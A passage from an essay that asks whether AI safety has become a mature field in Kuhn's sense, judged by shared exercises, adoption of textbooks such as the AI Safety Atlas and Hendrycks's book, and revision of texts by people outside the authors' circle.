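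Exercises with agreed answers would be another sign of a mature field. The calculations about RLHF and nines of reliability have such answers, but the reliability calculation comes from engineering. In the first week of Harvard's 2025 course, students could retrain a model on answers from another model with a "good persona" and see whether the retrained model's behaviour changed on other tasks. This is good research practice, and it could become an exemplar in Kuhn's sense if teachers elsewhere set the same exercise and agreed on what counts as a correct analysis.

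Adoption outside an author's own circle also matters. According to CeSIA's *Impact*, about 700 students a year use the *AI Safety Atlas* in courses. About 100 of them are at the French universities where Segerie has taught, and 250 attend ML4Good, a series of boot camps where he has also taught often. So

(100 + 250)/700 = 50 percent

are in programmes with a close link to one of the authors. Most of the others belong to AI safety groups, though a course at the University of British Columbia has used the book more than once. Hendrycks's book has a good example in Toronto, where a mathematics professor lists it as suggested reading, alongside another curriculum and lecture notes from three universities. Critics outside the field have not noticed a standard text. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that there was "no single text that unifies the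 AI safety community". They were explaining why they found the community hard to answer, so they had a reason to stress its divisions.

The last sign, revision by other people, will take longest to appear. Readers can already send corrections to Lambert and to the *AI Safety Atlas*, but the original authors still choose the chapters. A new edition would be convincing evidence of maturity if it came from researchers who had disagreed with the first author but still kept most of the book.
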